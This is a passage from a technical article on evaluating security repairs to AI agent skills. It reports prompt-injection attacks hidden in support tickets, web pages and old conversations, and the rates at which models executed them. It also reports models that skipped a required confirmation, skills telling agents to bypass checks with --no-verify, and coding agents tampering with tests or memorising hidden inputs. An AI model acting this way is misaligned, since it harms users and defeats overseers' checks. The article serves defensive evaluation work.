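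The researchers also attacked five of the flagged skills before and after patching. They ran an agent in an isolated container with each of six models and hid the attack in material the skill normally reads, such as a support ticket or a web page. They counted an attack only if it left a trace they could verify independently.

| Skill | Weakness | Attacks that worked before the patch | After |
|---|---|---|---|
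| A | Exposes a browser session in which the user is logged in | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| B | Runs web content in the shell | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C | Runs code that outsiders submit in pull requests | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| D | Inserts unchecked text into a shell command | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| E | Sends a login credential to a third party | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | | 13 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The drop from 13 to 3 is encouraging, but each combination of model and skill apparently had only one run, and models don't behave the same way every time. The attack on skill D failed even before the patch, and the table doesn't show whether any of the patched skills still worked.

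The three remaining failures all involved DeepSeek models. Skill A's patch told the agent to show the user a warning and wait for agreement before continuing. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the next script immediately without showing the warning. Mecca and colleagues call this patch correct and say the model ignored it. But if the security property is "nobody can use the browser session without the user's agreement", the patch doesn't satisfy it, because the model can fail to ask.

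Skill E's patch prohibited the agent from forwarding a login code but put the prohibition in the troubleshooting section. Two models went straight from loading the skill to running its publishing script, and neither mentioned the prohibition. Nothing had gone wrong, so they had no reason to consult that section.

Mecca and colleagues conclude that a patch must change the instruction or command that the normal workflow reaches, since an agent can bypass a warning or never encounter it. For skill E, that would mean changing the publishing step. A reviewer can check this by giving the agent an ordinary task, recording which steps it follows and which scripts it runs, and seeing whether the patch changed any of them. Skill A shows that changing the workflow may not be enough if the new step depends on the model's cooperation. All six models identified the risks in skills B and C, but some carried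 out the attacks anyway.

### Instructed and enforced limits

An *instructed limit* is a sentence that asks the agent not to do something. An *enforced limit* is a setting or program outside the agent that blocks the action regardless of what the agent decides. A check that the agent can switch off is only an instructed limit, even if it looks enforced. For example, Sanko and Tian found skills that tell agents to use the option `--no-verify`, which skips the checks that normally run before a code change is saved.

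Gandhi and colleagues count a patch as only a partial fix if all it does is tell the agent to ask for confirmation, because injected text may persuade the agent to ignore that instruction. If the flaw is in a skill's code, their system first looks for another skill that does the same job, and it proposes a code patch only if it finds none or the user declines the substitute. If the flaw is in the instructions, the system rewrites them and, if that isn't enough, recommends changing the host's permission settings.

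One case involved a skill that retrieved old conversations and another that sent messages through Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker could plant text that ended up in an old conversation and later made the agent send private information to someone else. The system compared eight other skills for sending Slack messages. Two of them included an instruction to ask for confirmation, which would have been only a partial fix. The system chose one that sends messages through a separate tool with its own approval setting, so the host could require approval for every Slack message and still let the agent run shell commands freely.

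Gandhi and colleagues tested the recommended remedies by repeating each attack three times. For 47 of 55 findings, the remedy stopped all three attempts and the skill could still do its documented task. Six remedies were partial, and they could not test the other two.

Rewritten instructions were the only remedy for 17 findings, and at least 11 of these must be among the 47 successes. Rewording can therefore be a real fix. For example, deleting the sentence about changing failed backup tests to passes removes the cause of the problem. Rewording is much less reliable when the danger is that an attacker could persuade the agent to misuse the access it still has.

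Three repetitions are also too few to show that a change of wording worked. Before any repair, GPT-5.2-Codex obeyed the planted Slack instruction in only 2 of 12 runs. An attack with that success rate would fail three times in a row about 58% of the time without any repair. Gandhi and colleagues required evidence that each remedy had taken effect, but that evidence is easier to get when the host refuses an action than when a model happens not to attempt it. The researchers also played the user and withheld approval for every harmful action. A real user who sees many approval requests might click "allow" without reading them.

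An enforced limit may not clear the scanner's finding, because it changes the host's settings and leaves the skill unchanged. An evaluation based on clearance rate would then count a verified fix as a failure.

### Three repairs to a skill that can run any command

Suppose a company uses an agent to investigate bug reports from customers. Step 3 of its skill is "Run any shell command that helps reproduce the problem", and the host allows every command without approval. The agent only needs to run the project's tests, using a script called `run_tests.sh`. The security property is that nothing in a bug report can make the agent run any other command. A scanner flags the original skill and accepts these three repairs.

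| Repair | New text of step 3 | Commands the host allows |
|---|---|---|
| Softer wording | "Use the terminal as appropriate to investigate the problem." | All |
| Warning | The original sentence, followed by "Reports may contain harmful commands, so ask the user first." | All |
| Enforced limit | "Run `run_tests.sh`." | Only `run_tests.sh` |

The enforced limit works only if the agent also cannot edit the script or the tests. Otherwise it could add any command to them and then run the permitted script.

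The test uses a harmless command that creates an empty file in a folder set aside for this purpose. It has three parts:

1. *Ordinary report.* Give the agent a normal bug report and check that it runs the tests and reports the result.
2. *Planted report.* Give it a report that asks it to create the file. Repeat this many times with several models, on the original skill and on each repair.
3. *Direct attempt.* Send the command through the agent's own shell tool, under the same host settings, without a model deciding whether to run it. This simulates an attacker who has completely persuaded the agent.

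The table shows the results one would expect.

| Version | Ordinary report | Planted report | Direct attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Works | Often creates the file | Creates the file | Flaw present |
| Softer wording | Works | Creates it about as often | Creates the file | Surface fix |
| Warning | Works, perhaps after a question to the user | Creates it less often | Creates the file | Partial fix |
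| Enforced limit | Works | Never creates it | Host refuses | Verified fix |

The planted report shows whether a repair is better than the softer wording, and the direct attempt shows whether it is an enforced limit or only a warning. If the warning were in a section the agent never reads, the planted report would succeed about as often as before, and the warning would also be a surface fix. The direct attempt should include variants, such as the permitted script followed by a second command on the same line. A host setting that blocked every command would pass the second and third parts but fail the first, so it would be a broken repair.

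A tester who used only planted reports with a cautious model could miss the differences. In the live runs by Mecca and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the attacks on all five original skills, so even an unrepaired skill would have looked safe. The result of the direct attempt doesn't depend on how cautious the model is.

### Paired test cases

Testing only harmful skills rewards a scanner or repair system that blocks too much. *RUNTIMETICKETS* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) therefore assembled 60 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless version of a skill and one task for both. In 48 pairs, the harmful version is a published skill with a published attack inserted, and the harmless version is the unaltered skill. The two versions often differ by only a few lines. The other 12 pairs are published skills with the same name that typically differ by hundreds of lines, so a scanner might tell them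 apart for reasons unrelated to the attack.

| Scanner | Harmful versions accepted | Harmless versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Skill Scanner | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) |
| SkillSpector | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |

Judged only on the harmful versions, SkillSpector looks almost perfect, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless ones.

The same pairs could test a repair system. After repair, the harmful version should resist the attack and still complete the task. The harmless version should also complete the task, ideally without having been changed. Reviewers can also use the harmless version as a reference for how the repaired skill should behave, much as they would use a trusted patch for program code.

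Gao and colleagues used some of the pairs to test an enforced limit on what an agent can send over the network. They describe a skill that emails a report to one recipient, and a harmful version that also sends that recipient a file of login credentials. A list of permitted recipients would allow both messages. In their system, a language model proposes limits for the task before the agent starts. Ordinary code outside the agent then checks the recipient, content and amount of everything the agent tries to send.

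| Limit on what the agent could send | Harmful runs in which an attack got through | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 0% |
| Fixed list of permitted recipients | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Limits written for the task | 0% | 0% |

These results cover only data leaving the agent's container, not damage to files inside it. The tasks also had a known recipient and a known result to deliver. Such limits would be harder to write for an agent that has to decide whom to contact and what to send.

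## How to build an evaluation that the scanner cannot mislead

The checks described so far apply to one repair at a time. To compare repair systems, or to decide whether to use one at all, a company needs to know how often each system removes the flaw. Suppose a company wants to evaluate an AI system on its own code and takes a random sample of 320 findings from its scanner's reports. (This running example uses invented numbers.)

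### Confirming the flaws and writing the properties

The company first has to determine which findings point to real flaws, because the system should get no credit for removing a flaw that never existed. To check a finding, someone tries the harmful action on the unrepaired code, for instance by running an exploit or making a request that the policy should refuse. In the example, this confirms 200 flaws. The other 120 findings go into a separate set, used to measure how often the system damages code that had no confirmed flaw.

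To confirm each flaw for VulnRepairEval, Wang and colleagues ran the exploit on the project as it stood just before the official security fix. To grade a repair, they ran the exploit in two containers that differed only in the patch, so nothing else could explain a change in the result. They had to leave out most of the vulnerabilities they started with, largely because they lacked a runnable public exploit. Flaws that have one may be easier or harder to repair than the rest, so an evaluation should report how many findings it excluded at this stage and why.

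For each confirmed flaw, one person should write down the security property, the required functions, and what would count as a partial fix before anyone sees a repair. Saving these decisions in a dated, read-only file makes it harder to adjust them to suit the results.

### Choosing and running the oracles

Each property needs at least one independent oracle. The scanner that supplied the findings is not independent, and a second scanner may not be either. Lunghi and colleagues note that Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks, such as `eval` and XML parsing. When Bandit guided Qwen2.5-Coder-14B through FDSP on RiskyPy, the share of programs that Semgrep flagged fell from 74.0% to 8.2%, although Semgrep had played no part. Using Semgrep as the independent check would therefore have shown a large improvement, even though the share of programs that were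 both working and secure fell from 31.5% to 27.4%.

Exploits, policy solvers and live attacks are better choices because they test what the repaired code allows. If the repair system needs some tests, the evaluator can hold back others. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures cheating by coding agents, removes a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. A genuine solution should do about equally well on the visible and hidden tests. But with exploits, the evaluator should keep close variants on the same side of the split. If five exploits use the same trick with different file names, a random split will probably put some on each side, and a filter against that trick will stop those on both sides.

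As when checking a single repair, the evaluator should first run every oracle on the original code. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a useful control by requiring that the exploit work again once the patch is removed. If it doesn't, something other than the patch may have stopped it, such as a crashed service or a file left over from the first run.

All 23 patches in that study passed this test, but the results came from the system's own transcript of the runs, and the researchers did not repeat the runs themselves. An evaluator should run the tests on a clean copy of the code, on a machine that the repair system can't reach.

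### Having people judge a random sample

Automated oracles catch only the failures they test for. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for large numbers of patches. A practical compromise is to have people judge a random sample of the patches.

The sample should include both repairs the oracles accepted and repairs they rejected, since an oracle can be wrong in either direction. A random number generator should pick them. If reviewers instead choose repairs that look suspicious, they may find more mistakes, but the error rate they find won't apply to the rest.

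In the P2Patch study, two reviewers worked independently, using a fixed list of questions, and didn't see the results of the hidden exploits. They then resolved their disagreements together. It is important to keep the verdicts they reached before discussing them, because these show how much the reviewers agreed.

Agreement between experts on whether a program is secure can be low. The two experts in the study by Lunghi and colleagues agreed on 33 of 50 programs, or 66%. Given how often each of them answered "secure", they would have agreed on about 47% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.36. One expert rated 30 programs secure and the other 17, so the measured security rate would be 60% or 34%, depending on whose ratings the evaluator used. That 26-percentage-point difference is larger than any improvement in working, secure programs that the study found.

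The same expert was more lenient in 15 of the 17 disagreements, which suggests that the two had different standards and weren't just making careless mistakes. Reviewers can address this by judging a practice set, discussing where they differed, and writing down the rule they will follow, such as whether a program has to resist an attacker who already has an account. They should then measure their agreement again on new cases. Judging a specific security property should also help, because the experts in the Python study had the broader task of deciding whether a program contained any exploitable vulnerability.

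### Scoring every outcome

The company now runs the repair system on the 200 confirmed flaws. The scanner stops reporting 160 of them. Of those 160 programs, 120 still perform their required functions, and 80 of the 120 also satisfy the security property. The other 40 working programs allow everything they allowed before, so they are surface fixes rather than partial ones.

| Outcome | Number | Share of all 200 flaws | Share of the 160 clearances |
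|---|---|---|---|
| Verified fix | 80 | 40% | 50% |
| Surface fix | 40 | 20% | 25% |
| Broken repair | 40 | 20% | 25% |
| Finding and flaw both remain | 40 | 20% | |

The clearance rate is 160 ÷ 200 = 80%, and the rate of verified fixes is 80 ÷ 200 = 40%. The last column is useful to a developer who has just seen a repair pass the scanner, because it shows that only half of such repairs are verified fixes. Comparisons between systems should use verified fixes as a share of all 200 flaws, because a system that cleared only ten findings and repaired all ten properly would score 100% in the last column while leaving 190 flaws in place.

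The oracles should also test the 40 programs that the scanner still flags, in case some of those repairs are sound. In this example, the flaw remains in all of them.

Every confirmed flaw stays in the denominator, including those that the system refused or failed to repair. Iranmanesh and colleagues followed this rule by scoring any vulnerability without an accepted repair as zero. In their results, GPT-5.6-luna's accepted repairs blocked an average of 90.9% of the hidden exploits that the official fixes block, a higher average than Claude Haiku 4.5's. But GPT-5.6-luna had accepted repairs for only 66 of the 101 vulnerabilities. Over all 101, its average was 59.4%, compared with 84.7% for Haiku.

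The average share of exploits blocked is a different measure from the share of flaws fixed. An attacker needs only one exploit that works, so a repair that blocks four out of five should count as a partial fix at best. With Haiku, P2Patch blocked every hidden exploit for 76 of the 101 vulnerabilities, or 75%.

The 40% in the example is an estimate from a sample, so the company should report it with an interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The *Wilson interval* is a good choice because it remains sensible for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of flaws and *z* is 1.96, then:

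centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 80 verified fixes out of 200, the interval runs from about 33.5% to 46.9%, with a centre of 40.2% and a half-width of 6.7 percentage points. At the same observed rate, it would run from 22% to 61% with only 20 flaws and from 37% to 43% with 1,000.

The same formula applies to the human review. If reviewers examine 30 accepted repairs and find no mistakes, up to about 11% of all accepted repairs could still be bad. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for a faulty oracle or for findings chosen because they were easy to test.

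### Testing the evaluator with control cases

An evaluator can be a test suite, a language model, a person or a combination of these. The company can measure the evaluator's reliability by giving it repairs whose correct verdict is already known. These *control cases* should include both good fixes and surface fixes.

The edits described earlier can supply surface fixes, such as replacing `s3:*` with `s3:?*` or adding a narrow statement beside a broad one. Good fixes can come from repairs that experts have checked and attacked. Some broken repairs are also worth including, as is some unrepaired code, because an evaluator that accepts the original flawed program isn't testing for the flaw.

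If a person or a language model does the judging, the controls should be mixed with the real repairs and look like them. A judge could otherwise recognise a planted case from its comments or its size. Suppose the company uses a language model as judge and gets these results:

| Control cases | Number | Accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known good fixes | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Known surface fixes | 50 | 10 | 80% |

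The judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good repairs that it accepts, is 0.9. Its *specificity*, the share of bad repairs that it rejects, is 0.8. (Studies of scanners often use these terms the other way round, with sensitivity meaning the share of flaws detected.)

The company should also look at which surface fixes the judge accepted. Suppose the 50 cases consist of five examples each of ten kinds of edit, and the judge accepted every example of two kinds and rejected the rest. It rejected 80% of the cases overall, but none of those two kinds. If the repair system makes those two kinds of edit much more often than the others, the judge will accept far more than 20% of its surface fixes. The random sample that people judged provides a second estimate of the error rates, based on repairs the system actually made.

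### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the language model judges all 200 repairs and accepts 100 of them, or 50%. Some of these are bad repairs that it wrongly accepted, and it has also rejected some good ones. If *t* is the true share of good repairs, the share that the judge accepts should be

accepted = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a correction by solving this equation for *t*:

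*t* = (accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula from 1978, which is also used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the company's judge, it gives (0.5 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43%, which is about 86 good repairs. The judge would accept 77 of them, along with 23 bad ones. The formula corrects the rate but doesn't show which accepted repairs are bad, so it doesn't make any single accepted repair safer to use.

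Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected score can be too high or too low. A judge that wrongly accepts many bad cases inflates a poor system's score, and one that wrongly rejects good cases lowers a strong system's score. For the company's judge, the two effects cancel out when two thirds of the repairs are good. The raw score is too high when the proportion is smaller and too low when it is larger.

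The corrected rate also needs a wider interval, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. The method that Lee and colleagues recommend accounts for uncertainty in both these estimates and the raw rate. With 50 good and 50 bad control cases, it gives an interval of about 27% to 57% for the company's corrected rate of 43%. An interval based only on the raw rate of 50% would run from 43% to 57%, which is much too narrow.

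More control cases would narrow the interval, but even with 200 of each type it would run from about 31% to 54%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 repairs. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten cases of each type, then adding more of the type that contributes more uncertainty. With 100 controls in total, the best split for this judge would be roughly 64 bad repairs and 36 good ones.

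#### Why one agreement figure is not enough

Studies often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. In the Python study, the two experts agreed with each other on 33 programs, and the judge matched them on 28 of those (84.9%). The sample is small, so the Wilson interval runs from 69% to 93%. The 84.9% also excludes the 17 programs that the experts disagreed about, which were probably the hardest to judge.

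A single agreement figure also isn't enough to make the correction, which requires sensitivity and specificity separately. The experts' totals imply that they both rated 15 of the 33 programs secure and 18 insecure. The judge made five mistakes. If it wrongly accepted five insecure programs, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 72%. If it wrongly rejected five secure ones, its sensitivity was 67% and its specificity 100%. Suppose the judge then rated half of a larger set secure. The corrected rate would be 31% in the first case and 75% in the second. The true rate probably lies between these extremes, but the gap is wide enough that a study should publish the full table of verdicts.

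#### When the correction makes things worse

The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad repairs equally often. When *J* is small, dividing by it magnifies every error. The company's judge has a *J* of 0.7. If its true specificity were 0.75 instead of 0.8, the corrected rate would fall from 43% to 38%. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the same 0.05 error would lower the corrected rate from 50% to 33%.

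A comparison of two repair systems can also be misleading if it uses the same judge error rates for both, because one system's mistakes may be harder for the judge to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this risk in detail.

Suppose 50% of system A's repairs are good, compared with 40% of system B's. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for A and only 0.6 for B, because B makes subtler surface fixes. The judge therefore accepts 55% of A's repairs and 60% of B's. If the company corrects both figures with A's error rates, it gets 50% for A and 57% for B, which increases the worse system's apparent lead from 5 percentage points to 7.

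Fiedler found an error of this kind in real data. He used language models to judge two other models' answers to biology exam questions. One judge's *J* was about 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each system, with intervals, and checking whether the difference could be zero. Even if it could be, using the same error rates may not be safe, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

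Another method, PPI++, starts with the human verdicts. Suppose reviewers judged a random 50 of the system's 200 repairs and found 42% of them good. The language model accepted 52% of the same 50 and 50% of all 200. This suggests the 50 were slightly better than average, so the simplest version of PPI++ lowers the human figure by two percentage points, to 40%. The full version sets how much of that adjustment to apply.

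In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ remained much more reliable than the Rogan-Gladen formula with shared error rates, but it needs human verdicts on a representative sample of each system's repairs. Lee and colleagues show that methods of this kind can give inaccurate estimates when that sample differs from the repairs under evaluation. The Rogan-Gladen formula still works when the sample has a different mix of good and bad cases, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. It therefore suits planted control cases, whose mix is artificial, while PPI++ makes better use of a random sample.

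### How evaluations go wrong

If evaluators score a system with the scanner that guided it, the score rises while independent measures stay flat, as in the Python study. Breaking the results down by outcome often shows why. On BaxBench, Steering cut the share of DeepSeek's applications that Semgrep flagged from 34.1% to 3.6%, but the share that worked and had no findings from either scanner rose only from 43.3% to 44.8%. Nearly all the cleared findings were in applications that no longer worked. An evaluator who sees a large drop in findings should check how many of the cleared programs still work.

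If an evaluation drops repairs it couldn't test, its results will cover fewer flaws than it started with. The Terraform study's judges, for example, saw only 14 of 68 real-world repairs in the main analysis. Suppose the company could test only 170 of its 200 repairs and found 80 verified fixes. Dropping the other 30 would give a rate of 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all 30 were bad, to 55%, if all were good. Publishing this range is better than choosing a single figure. The evaluator should also compare how many of each system's repairs couldn't be tested, because dropping them would favor a system whose repairs often break the test environment.

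Judging too few cases produces wide intervals and conclusions that would change if two or three verdicts were different. Alsaid and colleagues give an interval of 45% to 88% for their 71.4%. The best model in VulnRepairEval repaired 5 of 23 vulnerabilities, for a Wilson interval of 10% to 42%. Repeating the same tasks helps less than it seems to. The 219 programs that Qwen2.5-72B wrote for RiskyPy came from 73 tasks, and three attempts at one task are likely to succeed or fail together, so an interval that treats the programs as 219 separate tasks will be too narrow.

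A similar problem arises if one rule dominates the sample, as in the Terraform study. Suppose 120 of the company's 200 flaws come from one rule, and the system fixes 12 of those (10%) and 68 of the other 80 (85%), for an overall rate of 40%. If the common rule accounted for only 20 of the 200 flaws, the same system would score about 78%. The evaluator can detect this by reporting each rule separately and recalculating the total without the largest one. To calculate the interval, the evaluator can repeatedly sample whole rules at random, instead of single flaws, and measure how much the rate varies. Five or six rules are too few for a dependable interval, however many flaws each contains.

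The last common fault is to let the repair system read or edit the checks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the traces this leaves in coding agents' work. An agent that tampers with the checks changes tests, expected outputs or the settings that decide which tests run. An agent that has fitted its code to visible tests may leave their sample inputs, file names or expected text in the program. Some agents also write about hidden tests or the grading process while deciding what to change. Such remarks are a reason to look more closely, but they don't prove that the repair is bad, because an agent can mention a test while trying not to alter it.

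Read-only checks prevent tampering, but the system can still learn what they contain. This shows up as a gap between its results on visible and hidden tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps on 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests covered single features, and the hidden tests combined them. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. In one extreme case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that relied on a table of memorised test inputs.

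Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming, which is probably too strict. Making several features work together is harder than making each one work alone, so a program that was unfinished but not gamed would also show a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could reflect less skill. Evaluators of repairs can avoid this ambiguity by making the visible and hidden tests equally difficult.

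### Replacing oracles once a system is tuned on them

An oracle loses its independence when developers use its results to improve the repair system, even if they never look at the tests. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its system on 200 flaws, and each version has a true success rate of 40%. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 46% on average. The team would choose that version and report an improvement that doesn't exist.

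Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden scores persisted as agents kept revising their programs, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew. With OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the largest gap came from a search method that always kept the version with the best visible score.

A company can manage this by dividing its oracles and flaws into three sets. Developers use the first set freely, the second only to choose between versions, and the third only to test a final version. Once results from the third set influence a further change, that set becomes part of the first and the company needs a new third set.

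The new tests should contain different kinds of attack, not just the old attacks with new values. They should also cover recent flaws, because a model may have memorised the fixes for older public ones. The old tests are still useful for detecting whether a later version has reintroduced a problem.

New tests may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the evaluator should keep a copy of the system from before the tuning and run both versions on both sets. Suppose the rates of verified fixes are:

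| Version | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 55% |
| After tuning | 80% | 60% |

The new tests are slightly harder, since even the untuned version scores five percentage points lower on them. Tuning raises the score by 20 points on the old tests but only five on the new ones. The other 15 points probably come from fitting the system to the old tests.

A language model that serves as judge needs the same treatment. A system tuned on its verdicts may learn to make the surface fixes that the judge accepts. The judge's specificity would then fall for that system while its results on the original control cases stayed the same, so the Rogan-Gladen formula would give too high a rate. Before each major comparison, the company should add surface fixes from the newest version of the system to the control cases and remeasure the judge's error rates.
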